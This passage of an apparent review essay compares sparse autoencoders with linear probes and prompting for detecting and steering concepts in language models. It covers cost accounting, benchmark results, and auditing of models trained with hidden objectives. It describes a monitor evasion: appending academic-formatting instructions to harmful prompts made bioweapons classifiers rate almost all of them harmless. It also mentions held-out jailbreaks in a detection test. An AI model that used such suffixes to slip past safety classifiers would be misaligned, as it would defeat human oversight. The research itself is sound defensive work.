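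Producing the list of concepts also had a cost. Wu and colleagues took it from published descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents, so other people had already trained and labelled an SAE before the cheap method could be trained on those concepts. The low price is fair for an engineer who wants to flag harmful requests, because that engineer already knows the concept and doesn't need the list. It is less fair as the price of a whole dictionary for someone who doesn't know in advance which concepts to include.

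The low price also affects how much an SAE can save. Wu and colleagues tested a version of their SAE method that uses the labelled examples to choose a latent. Both methods then need the same labels, so the labelling cost cancels out of $b - v$. The remaining difference, between the cost of fitting a probe and the cost of scoring a dictionary of latents, is probably a few cents at most, and the probe could be cheaper. If the SAE saved one cent per task, an SAE collection that cost 90,000 dollars would need 9 million tasks to break even. The SAE saves a meaningful amount only if it lets people skip most of the labelling, for example by choosing a latent from its description. Even then, they need some labelled examples to test whether the latent works.

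### Which cost to charge

An engineer whose product runs on Gemma 2 can download the SAEs in Gemma Scope. Google has already paid to train them, so only the marginal cost, $v$, should affect the engineer's decision. This is the best argument for treating public SAEs as free, but it applies only to models that have them.

A company with a private model has no SAE to download, so it has to compare the full cost of training one with the savings it expects. If it has only one task in mind, it should count the whole cost against that task, as should a researcher who trains an SAE for one experiment. A laboratory deciding whether to build the next public collection should also use the full cost, because it has not yet spent the money.

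Charging each task an equal share of the training cost, $F/N$, is a compromise for judging a whole research programme. In the invented example, the cost per task ranges from far above the probe's 50 dollars to well below it, depending on the rule used.

| Rule | Cost per task with the SAE (dollars) | Cheaper than the probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost on a single task | 1,000,005 | No |
| Share among 1,000 tasks | 1,005 | No |
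| Share among 100,000 tasks | 15 | Yes |
| Marginal cost only | 5 | Yes |

To calculate a share, somebody has to choose $N$, usually before most of the uses exist. People who build SAEs have a reason to count every use they hope for, and critics have a reason to count only the published successes. Downloads are easy to count but overstate the benefit. If someone downloads an SAE, tries it and then uses a linear probe instead, the SAE has saved nothing. Given the formula, a natural rule is to count only the tasks for which people use the SAE in place of the baseline. The developers of a public collection don't know most of these people. In Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority but hopes the community will find the new collection useful.

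It is also unclear how much of the compute used to train a collection of SAEs should count toward each task. Wu and colleagues worked with only four layers across two Gemma models, so counting all 2,000 SAEs toward their work seems excessive. Lieberum and colleagues think a comprehensive collection is essential for more ambitious work, such as tracing a computation through many layers. If they are right, most of the compute should count toward that work. Overlapping projects complicate the count further. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 14 GPUs to train SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models. At around the same time, Alibaba's Qwen team was working on the base versions of two of those models. Both groups work at Alibaba, but the compute for each collection now has to be divided among that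 collection's own users.

Baselines have one-time costs too. Nobody counts the training of GPT-4o mini as part of the cost of a linear probe, although GPT-4o mini wrote the probe's examples. OpenAI's price presumably includes part of that training cost, spread over a huge number of customers. A comparison is lopsided if it counts the cost of developing an SAE but ignores the cost of developing the tools behind the baseline. A paper is most useful if it reports $F$, $v$ and $b$ separately, in hours and tokens as well as money, so that readers can put in their own $N$.

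### Labelling, new models and running costs

Describing the latents is a separate cost. McDougall and colleagues write and check descriptions automatically. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and passages that don't, and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict which passages in a shuffled set activate the latent. If this costs one cent per latent, describing 16,384 latents costs 164 dollars. Describing all of the more than 30 million latents in Gemma Scope would cost over 300,000 dollars, more than three times the estimate for compute above. A team can avoid most of this cost by describing only the latents that activate on its own examples, which moves the cost from $F$ to $v$.

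A more serious problem is that $F$ recurs with each new language model. If the company in the example replaces its model every six months, it has to find 22,200 tasks in that time, or about 120 a day. Linear probes also need retraining, but most of the labelled text, which was the expensive part, can be reused. One way to make an SAE last longer is to adapt it to a new version of the model. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs for the base versions and trained them further on conversations, which took less training than starting from scratch. This works between two versions of the same model, but a new generation of models would probably need new SAEs.

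Running costs can outweigh the saving on setup. Encoding a trillion tokens with 16,384 latents in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 80 hours on the GPU assumed above, or 160 dollars, while each task saved only 45 dollars. Depending on the SAE's design, a deployed monitor that needs only twenty latents may not have to compute the rest. In Gemma Scope's SAEs, each latent has its own threshold, so an engineer can compute just those twenty. This takes about twenty times as much computation as a linear probe, which is still very little. An SAE that keeps only the $k$ largest latents doesn't allow this, because finding the largest requires computing all of them.

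### Sharing one dictionary among several models

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) try to avoid retraining for each new model. They train a single dictionary of 65,536 latents, which they call an atlas, on the activations of four language models together. To add a new model, they run the same text through all five models and fit a linear decoder that predicts the new model's activations from the atlas's latents. The descriptions of those latents carry over unchanged. They then train a small additional SAE on whatever the decoder fails to reconstruct, which is where anything peculiar to the new model should show up.

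Wu and Che tested this by training hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, into a Mistral model and a Qwen model. They then ranked latents by how much more active they were when the model pursued its objective than on control prompts. With the atlas, a latent for the hidden objective always ranked first. On Mistral, they also retrained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by two models. The best relevant latent ranked twelfth on average with the SAE and ninth with the crosscoder, though both figures varied by five or six places between runs.

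Their comparison of training requirements is even more favourable to the atlas. It lists 400 million training tokens for each retrained dictionary, but only 52,622 tokens to fit the atlas's decoder and 360 transcripts to train the small SAE. These figures cover only the training done for each new model and leave out the 150 million tokens used to train the atlas itself. If each of those tokens passed once through all four models, that adds up to 600 million tokens processed, compared with 400 million for one retrained SAE. On this count, the atlas requires less processing than retraining once there are two new models. Its dictionary is also sixteen times larger than the retrained ones, which probably delays the break-even point to the third model. That is still a good result for someone who audits many models, but a much smaller saving than the 7,600-fold difference between 400 million and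 52,622 tokens.

The comparison also leaves out some work that must be repeated for every audit. Somebody has to run the four original models alongside the new one, and describe and check the small SAE's latents again. The comparison should also include an ordinary SAE trained on the same 360 transcripts. The model often pursues its planted objective in those transcripts, so the small SAE may find the objective easily even without an atlas. The ordinary SAE would take almost as little compute to train, and would show how much of the improvement comes from the atlas.

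### Solving for the sparse code on each input

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, also write about amortisation in SAEs, but they use the word for something other than sharing a one-time cost among tasks. Given an activation $h$ and a dictionary $W$, one can search directly for the sparse code $z$ that best explains the activation:

$$\min_z\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

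The second term is a sparsity penalty like the one in SAE training, here the sum of the absolute values in $z$. An algorithm called FISTA solves this problem by improving a guess step by step, often more than 100 times for each activation. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with a single pass learned from training data, which Barin-Pacela and colleagues call amortising. Unlike dividing the training compute among more tasks, which doesn't change the results, this replacement can make them worse, especially when concepts appear in combinations that the training data lacked.

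Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations whose true dictionary they knew. The task was to detect one concept in combinations withheld from training. The search was about 97% accurate with the true dictionary. With the SAE's own dictionary, it was hardly better than the SAE's encoder, because many of its directions were wrong. The extra computation therefore helps only if the dictionary is good. When they also used the search to learn the dictionary, accuracy reached 92% in settings with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, this method also learned poor dictionaries and did worse than the probe.

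They also ran the method on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with eight text-classification datasets. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for the SAE and 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations. These datasets don't withhold any combinations of concepts, so the results may understate the benefit of the search. But the search takes much more computation. Each step of FISTA multiplies by the dictionary twice, and an encoder multiplies only once, so 100 steps take about 200 times as much computation as encoding, unless the software takes advantage of the zeros in the code. For 16,384 latents, this is about 15 billion operations per token, nearly three times what the language model itself needs. The linear probe uses fewer than 5,000 and was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate.

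## Experiments on detecting labelled concepts

An SAE is worth using as a detector only if a classifier on its latents does about as well as one on the raw activations. Researchers had reason to expect it to do better, because an SAE probe uses only a few latents, each of which should stand for one concept, so it is less likely to overfit than a linear probe with thousands of weights. But the SAE computes its latents from the same activations and loses some information in the process. The first experiments seemed to favour the SAE, but most of its advantage disappeared when researchers compared it with better probes.

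### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic and asked readers to treat them like results from a lab meeting. They trained two classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts on subjects related to biological weapons, one using SAE latents and the other using raw activations from the model's middle layer. They trained both on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set of human prompts.

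A prompt has many tokens, but the classifier needs a single list of numbers. The simplest solution is to use only the last token. Bricken and colleagues also tried max-pooling, which takes the highest value that each SAE latent reaches anywhere in the prompt. With max-pooling, the latents matched or slightly outperformed the raw activations on the synthetic prompts, but did slightly worse on the human prompts. The latents had their clearest advantage on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. There they reached an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw activations.

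The SAE behind that result was trained on a mixture that was 90% biology text. That text needs no labels, so this doesn't break the rule of equal labels, but the result may not carry over to a general-purpose SAE. Bricken and colleagues themselves called raw activations a strong baseline, and possibly the better choice when accuracy matters most.

Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations, taking the highest value of each coordinate. This treats both methods identically, but it suits only the latents. A latent's maximum shows whether its concept came up anywhere in the prompt. A single coordinate's maximum usually doesn't show this, because the model represents concepts as directions that involve many coordinates. Suppose a model represents harm as the sum of two coordinates, and a harmless prompt has two tokens with activations $(3, -3)$ and $(-3, 3)$. The sum is 0 for both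 tokens, but max-pooling gives $(3, 3)$, which sums to 6, so the pooled activation looks harmful although neither token does. They suspected that pooling could be improved for both methods, and suggested letting the classifier learn which tokens to attend to.

The latents also exposed a flaw in the training data. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit or italic headings. In the synthetic data, such instructions appeared mostly in harmless prompts. Bricken and colleagues wrote three endings in this style and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Both classifiers, including the one that had never used the SAE, then rated almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless.

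For comparison, they also looked for an attack using the raw activations. They took the coordinates with the largest weights, read the prompts that activated them most, and arrived at endings such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which fooled neither classifier very often. The SAE was more useful on this downstream task, but the baseline has the same weakness as coordinate-wise pooling, since it relies on single coordinates being meaningful. A stronger baseline would apply the whole linear probe to a large amount of text and read the passages with the highest scores.

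### From 60 datasets to 113

Anthropic's experiment covered one task. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels tested SAE probes on over 60 datasets in a two-week research sprint, described in their LessWrong post *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* On test data, an SAE probe beat the baseline 27% of the time across all training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, it beat the baseline on more than 40% of datasets, and when they flipped more, on over 60%. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit.

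Such counts are hard to act on. Even if an SAE probe wins on 40% of noisy datasets, an engineer with one noisy dataset doesn't know whether it is among them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that a later attempt to choose between methods using validation data didn't reliably pick the better one. Win rates also mean less as the noise increases. Once half the labels are wrong, the labels carry no information, so both probes would be useless and each would win about half the time.

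Kantamneni and colleagues withdrew the earlier conclusion in their full study, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They had expanded the collection to 113 yes-or-no tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as deciding whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to ones that are hard even for people, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training examples per task.

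The baselines were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations:

- logistic regression, which is the linear probe
- logistic regression after compressing the activations to their main directions of variation (PCA)
- nearest neighbours, which gives a new example the label of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each method had ten possible settings. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or one million latents. The linear probe, a logistic regression on the raw activations, was most often the best baseline, so it would have been hard to beat even without the other four baselines.

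Two design choices could have affected the result in opposite directions. Kantamneni and colleagues chose the SAEs and the numbers of latents partly by looking at test scores, which slightly favours the SAE probes. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that some concepts may have a clear latent only at another layer, which would hurt a probe on a few latents more than a linear probe that can combine thousands of weak signals. The commenter suggested adding probes at several layers to the candidates. Someone replying accepted the point in principle but doubted it would make much difference.

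### The quiver test

Kantamneni and colleagues used their "quiver of arrows" test to measure what an engineer would gain by having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they choose a method by validation AUROC, once without SAE probes among the candidates and once with them, and compare the test AUROCs of the two choices. If $B$ is the set of baselines, $S$ the set of SAE probes, and $V(m)$ and $T(m)$ the validation and test scores of method $m$, the gain is

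$$G = T(m_{B \cup S}) - T(m_B), \qquad m_A = \arg\max_{m \in A} V(m)$$

Here $m_A$ is the method in the set $A$ with the highest validation score. Averaging $G$ over all the datasets gives the overall value of adding SAE probes.

The gain $G$ can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.87. The engineer would switch to the SAE probe and lose 0.03 on test data. If the SAE probe had scored 0.90 on validation data, the engineer would have kept the baseline, and $G$ would be zero whatever the SAE probe's test score.

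With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks $G$ is zero by definition, so the average can't move far. If each of the 14 switches had lowered the score by 0.01, the average would have dropped by only about 0.001. The test shows that SAE probes added nothing overall, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much worse they are. A direct comparison is more informative, and Kantamneni and colleagues report that the best SAE probe also trailed the baseline on average in every condition. This result also answers the possible objection that adding several SAE probes to the quiver at once gives more chances for one of them to look good on validation data by luck.

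Kantamneni and colleagues didn't expect SAE probes to outperform the baselines when data was plentiful, so they designed four harder conditions in which fewer, more meaningful inputs should help.

| Condition | What they varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 20 training sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver test |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver test |
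| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Shifted data | 8 datasets with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

In the first three conditions, SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any setting. This held even with a handful of examples, where most methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The quiver test doesn't suit the last two conditions, because flipped labels or unshifted examples make validation scores a poor predictor of test scores. On shifted data, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

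They repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, except those on shifted data, and again found no average gain, though a few individual tasks favoured the SAE more strongly than any had on Gemma.

### Reading every token

None of these results contradicts Anthropic's directly, because Bricken and colleagues had pooled latents over the whole prompt and the 113-dataset experiments used only the last token. So Kantamneni and colleagues drew 60 datasets at random and max-pooled the latents. To give the baseline the same access, they also trained attention-pooled probes on the raw activations. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the probe's score is

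$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t\,(h_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{h_t \cdot q}}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} e^{h_u \cdot q}}$$

The vectors $v$ and $q$ are both learned in training, and each has as many entries as an activation. The vector $v$ scores each token, as an ordinary linear probe would. The vector $q$ determines each token's weight $a_t$, and the weights sum to 1.

For example, suppose that the middle one of three tokens indicates that a request is harmful. If $h_t \cdot v$ is $-1$, $2$ and $-1$ for the three tokens, a last-token probe gives a score of $-1$, and a plain average gives $0$. If $h_t \cdot q$ is $0$, $3$ and $0$, the attention weights are about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the attention-pooled score is 1.73. Unlike coordinate-wise max-pooling, attention pooling scores each token's full activation before combining the tokens, so it never mixes coordinates from different tokens.

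| What the SAE probes used | What the baselines used | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention-pooled, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

Pooling therefore made the SAE probes look nine times as successful, and giving the baseline the same access removed more than half the wins. Anthropic's small advantage may have had the same cause, although Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't check this without its dataset. The remaining 8.7% is higher than 2.2%, so pooling probably helps SAE probes a little more than linear ones.

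These percentages represent very few datasets. They match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, but none matches a whole number of wins out of 60, so some of the 60 datasets seem to be missing from the count. If so, the attention-pooled probe changed the outcome on about five datasets. It wasn't always the better baseline. Its AUROC was 0.903 on questions about physical common sense, compared with 0.885 for the last-token probe, but 0.935 on recognising journalists, compared with 0.961. This is a good reason to keep both probes as candidates and choose between them using validation data.

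### A latent that knew only English, and one that caught bad labels

Kantamneni and colleagues examined single latents to find out why SAE probes lose, which averages over many datasets don't explain. Single latents are also easier to examine than a linear probe. For the "living room" task, one latent with the description "mentions of living rooms or parlors" had an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the test prompts into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 languages, the latent responded most strongly to English and not at all to French.

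The description was accurate for English text, so an engineer reading it would not have learned that the latent could fail on other languages. A monitor built on such a latent could miss a harmful request because the user wrote it in another language. The linear probe was also trained only on English, but it did better on the translated tasks, probably because part of the direction it learned is shared across several languages. In their earlier post, Subhash and Josh attributed the failure to the Gemma SAEs being trained mostly on English. This explanation would make the failure a fault of these SAEs rather than of the method, and it is consistent with Anthropic's opposite result on translated prompts.

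They also tested whether the SAE probes had relied on irrelevant latents. For three tasks with shifted data, OpenAI's o1 model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on a question-answering task, far less than the shift had lowered it, and didn't help on the third task. The ranking was also unreliable, since for "living room" o1 ranked a latent about laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French prompts.

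The most favourable case for SAEs came from CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the million-latent SAE responded to ungrammatical text, and many of its apparent mistakes were sentences like "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences and treated the majority vote as the correct label. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's labels were wrong. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent beat an SAE probe with 128 latents, which clearly beat logistic regression.

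Across all the sentences, though, the latent, both probes and CoLA's own labels had about the same accuracy, which for the labels is 75% by construction. If the latent classified, say, 60% of the mislabelled sentences correctly, it must have classified about 80% of the others correctly to reach the same total. It is still useful for finding sentences to check, because it wasn't trained on the labels and so its errors differ from theirs. The estimate that 25% of the labels are wrong is also uncertain. When linguistics students judged CoLA sentences for its creators, their majority disagreed with only 13% of the labels, and the language models were also prompted to require correct punctuation.

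Logistic regression also found bad labels. "Susan hopes herself to sleep" was labelled grammatical, but it was among the sentences that the regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. In another dataset, an SAE latent for full stops separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing, because ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop. When the researchers ran the linear probe on over 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most to punctuation. They still found the SAE latents easier to use, since public tools already display descriptions and examples for each one. A linear probe also gives only one overall score, so running it on ordinary text might miss a shortcut that is only the second or third strongest influence on that score.

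The latents also revealed a problem with the 113 datasets. A single latent for mathematical notation reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic tasks, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute to the length of the texts. A classifier that only counts tokens might do nearly as well, so high scores on these tasks are weak evidence that any method has detected the topic.

### Harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks

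Smith and colleagues tested one safety task in more depth. Their training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples drawn from different datasets.

Smith and colleagues also kept some jailbreaks out of the training data. Training included four kinds, among them role-play prompts and a string of characters from an automated attack, while the shifted test used two others, "Evil Confidant" and "Pliny". Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent. In training, the user might ask how many words a harmful request contained, and in the shifted test, for synonyms of its key words. A detector that only reacted to dangerous vocabulary would fail on these prompts.

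At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 under the shift. No single SAE latent fitted even the training data well. Probes with about twenty latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the shifted ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs. The team suspected that the original SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on chat data, so it trained new SAEs and fine-tuned others on such data. This closed about half the gap, and the several training procedures the team tried gave similar results.

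Choosing only a few latents explains just part of the loss. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation, which has as many numbers as the original. On familiar prompts, this probe's AUROC was only 0.002 below that of a probe on the original activations, but on shifted prompts it was 0.048 below. With the fine-tuned SAEs, the gap on shifted prompts was still 0.039. So the SAEs had discarded information that the linear probe needed for shifted prompts, and no choice of latents could have recovered it fully.

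Max-pooling made little difference on this task. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma gathers the relevant information at the token that marks the end of the user's turn, so a probe on that token alone misses little of it. The evidence in Anthropic's task may have been spread more widely through the prompt.

The SAEs did help before the comparison began. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless data contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences, then trained both kinds of probe on the cleaned data. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same shortcuts and done worse under the shift. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this "slightly stacks the deck against SAEs", but think they could have found the problems without an SAE, given more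 time. Their result is good evidence that a linear probe is the better detector once the data are clean, but weaker evidence that a team with only linear probes would have reached 0.999.

### A positive result with a weaker baseline

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested SAEs from Gemma Scope on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic comments in five languages. They summed each latent over all the tokens, set it to 1 if the sum was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the entire dictionary instead of choosing a few latents.

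They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On toxic comments, the SAE classifier scored between 0.85 and 0.90, a probe on the raw activations between 0.80 and 0.85, and classifiers on a small set of chosen latents between 0.75 and 0.80. The order stayed the same with only a fraction of the training data. In another experiment, classifiers on the latents predicted whether a Gemma model would answer a question correctly, and they generally did better than classifiers on the raw activations.

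However, the probe on the raw activations used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. The gain could therefore come from using SAE latents or from covering more of the text. The other baseline, a classifier on weighted word counts, covers the whole text but uses nothing from inside the model. An attention-pooled probe on the same datasets would help separate the two explanations. Because the SAE classifier sums each latent over tokens, it may also be partly measuring text length. A latent that averages 0.01 per token passes the threshold once a text is longer than 100 tokens, so long texts switch on more latents.

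The paper's results are less uniform than its summary suggests. When Gallifant and colleagues trained on one language and tested on another, using all the latents gave the highest individual scores, but using a selection of 10 to 50 gave scores that were higher on average and varied less.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion to zeros and ones in their pooled experiments, and it made the SAE probes worse. However, they took the maximum over tokens instead of the sum and kept only 128 latents, so their result doesn't refute the positive one. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may come from the tasks or from how each group selected latents, and leave the question to later work.

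In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues try to reconcile the two studies. They accept that a stronger baseline reduced the SAE's advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, where everything else stayed the same, but they warn against explaining the whole disagreement this way. Both groups tested pooling, so pooling alone can't explain the difference, and the studies also differ in their data, selection of latents and classifiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine each SAE with each way of selecting latents, and compare every combination with linear probes given the same labels and tuning budget.

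This caution seems right, but the negative results are still stronger evidence because they come from comparisons in which the baseline had the same access to the text. The main positive result lacks such a baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when the target is known and labelled examples are available.

### Tests from 2026

Most of this evidence concerns Gemma 2, a model family released in 2024. A comparison by He and colleagues shows that public SAEs now exist for Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, but later researchers have often reused the 113 datasets on Gemma 2 to rank SAEs against each other. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that one of its SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter model had an average AUROC of 0.79 with one latent and 0.86 with five.

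*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces an SAE design that clearly outperformed existing ones on the detection tasks in SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs, but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets. Testing only on SAEBench would have made the advance in detection look much larger.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) extends the comparison with linear probes to another model family. Linear probes on the full activations averaged about 86% accuracy on Qwen-2.5-7B and on two sizes of Gemma 2. Probes on latents from the paper's modified SAE, together with the largest single component of the activations, reached between 79% and 81%. Probes on twenty randomly chosen latents reached only 46% to 48%, so the SAE probes captured much of the relevant information. Part of the remaining gap may be because the SAE probes used only a small number of latents, while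 the linear probes could use thousands of inputs.

With real language models, the labels may not match any concept the model uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations, where the experimenters know exactly which concepts are present. The best SAE detected these concepts with an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts. Badly chosen labels therefore can't fully explain the SAE's disadvantage. But the probes learned from about 1.6 million labelled activations, so an engineer with a few dozen examples couldn't expect the same score.

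## Experiments that set steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A linear probe is a strong baseline for detecting a concept but a weak one for steering, where people already rely on prompting and fine-tuning. AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, tests both tasks with the same concepts and training data. SAEs did badly on both. Most of the later debate has been about whether the problem was the SAEs, the way people chose and labelled their latents, or the choice of prompting as a baseline.

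### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues used layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, both instruction-tuned. For each of these four layers, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents and collected 144 training examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive half by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into the answer. The negative half consists of Gemma's own replies to other instructions. The test set of about 72 examples per concept also contains hard negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banking, a hard negative might mention a river bank.

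In the steering test, each method has to make Gemma bring up the concept while it answers an instruction from AlpacaEval, a collection of user requests. GPT-4o mini then gives the reply three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: $c$ for how well it includes the concept, $i$ for how well it relates to the instruction, and $f$ for fluency. The reply's score is the harmonic mean of the three,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

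or zero if any rating is zero.

One published example pairs the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" with an instruction to explain natural selection. With a prompt, Gemma's reply compared evolution to an artist patiently chiselling a sculpture. Its ratings were $c = 1$, $i = 2$ and $f = 2$, for a score of $3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5$. With an SAE latent, the reply said that natural selection "was a resounding success!" and praised the turnout. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. A third method, at a low strength, produced a relevant reply without the concept. Its ratings of 0, 2 and 1 have an ordinary average of 1, but its score is zero.

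No reply can score between 0 and 1, because the lowest ratings that avoid a zero are 1, 1 and 1. SAEs averaged 0.165, so at least 83% of their replies scored zero. Those replies left out the concept, ignored the instruction or were unreadable.

The table gives averages over the four sites.

| Method | What it needs for each concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
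| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt | A description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 144 labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag-of-words | 144 labelled examples | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE, latent with the published label | A description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA | 72 positive examples | Not tested | 0.615 |

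Difference-in-means uses the direction from the average negative activation to the average positive one, as in the Golden Gate Bridge example. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, also learns a single direction, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the positive replies more probable when it is added to the activations. For the prompt, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write an instruction to bring up the concept, and they placed this instruction before the user's request.

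Prompting also gained the most from a larger model. Its average rose from 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the SAE's stayed between 0.16 and 0.17. When the methods were compared concept by concept, with ties counted as half a win, prompting beat the SAE 94.5% of the time and LoRA beat the SAE 82.5% of the time. Difference-in-means won only 58.7% of its comparisons with the SAE, so it steered only slightly better.

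### What the detection test measured

Using labels to choose the latent raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary and the test examples were the same, so most of the SAE's failure at detection came from using the wrong latent. For most concepts the dictionary contained a good detector, but the published description was attached to a different latent. Wu and colleagues scored the chosen latents on separate test examples, so searching many latents didn't inflate the result.

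Selecting the SAE feature with labelled examples helps the SAE less than it seems to, because anyone with 144 labelled examples can also compute a difference in means, which takes no training and scored 0.942. The label-selected SAE is useful mainly as a diagnostic, to separate the quality of the dictionary from the quality of its feature labels.

The bag-of-words classifier only counts words and does not use Gemma's activations, yet its average score was within 0.003 of the label-selected SAE's, and it beat the SAE at two of the four sites. The best method, difference-in-means, scored only 0.028 higher than the classifier. These results cast more doubt on the test than on any method in it, because a detector can do well on most of these concepts without any information about what the model represents.

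The way Wu and colleagues made the data probably explains this. A language model that has to work a concept into an unrelated answer tends to use the obvious words. The positive and negative training examples also come from different models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma, and a word counter can learn the differences in their phrasing. The hard negatives didn't lower the bag-of-words score very far, although they should have exposed both shortcuts, since GPT-4o mini generated them too and they contain misleading words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline exploits statistical biases in machine-written text. The steering results, or the more varied datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, are better tests of whether a method reads concepts from inside a model.

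The prompt's score of 0.929 also deserves some caution. GPT-4o mini answered the prompt after having written the positive examples, which probably helped it. But it could answer only 0, 1 or 2, and such coarse ratings produce many ties, each of which counts as half a mistake. Without using any labels, the prompt still came within 0.013 of the best method.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

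Linear probes and difference-in-means were almost equally good at detection, but difference-in-means scored more than twice as high at steering. The SAE with the published label was much worse than either at detection but beat the probe at steering. Choosing latents by detection accuracy slightly lowered the SAE's steering score.

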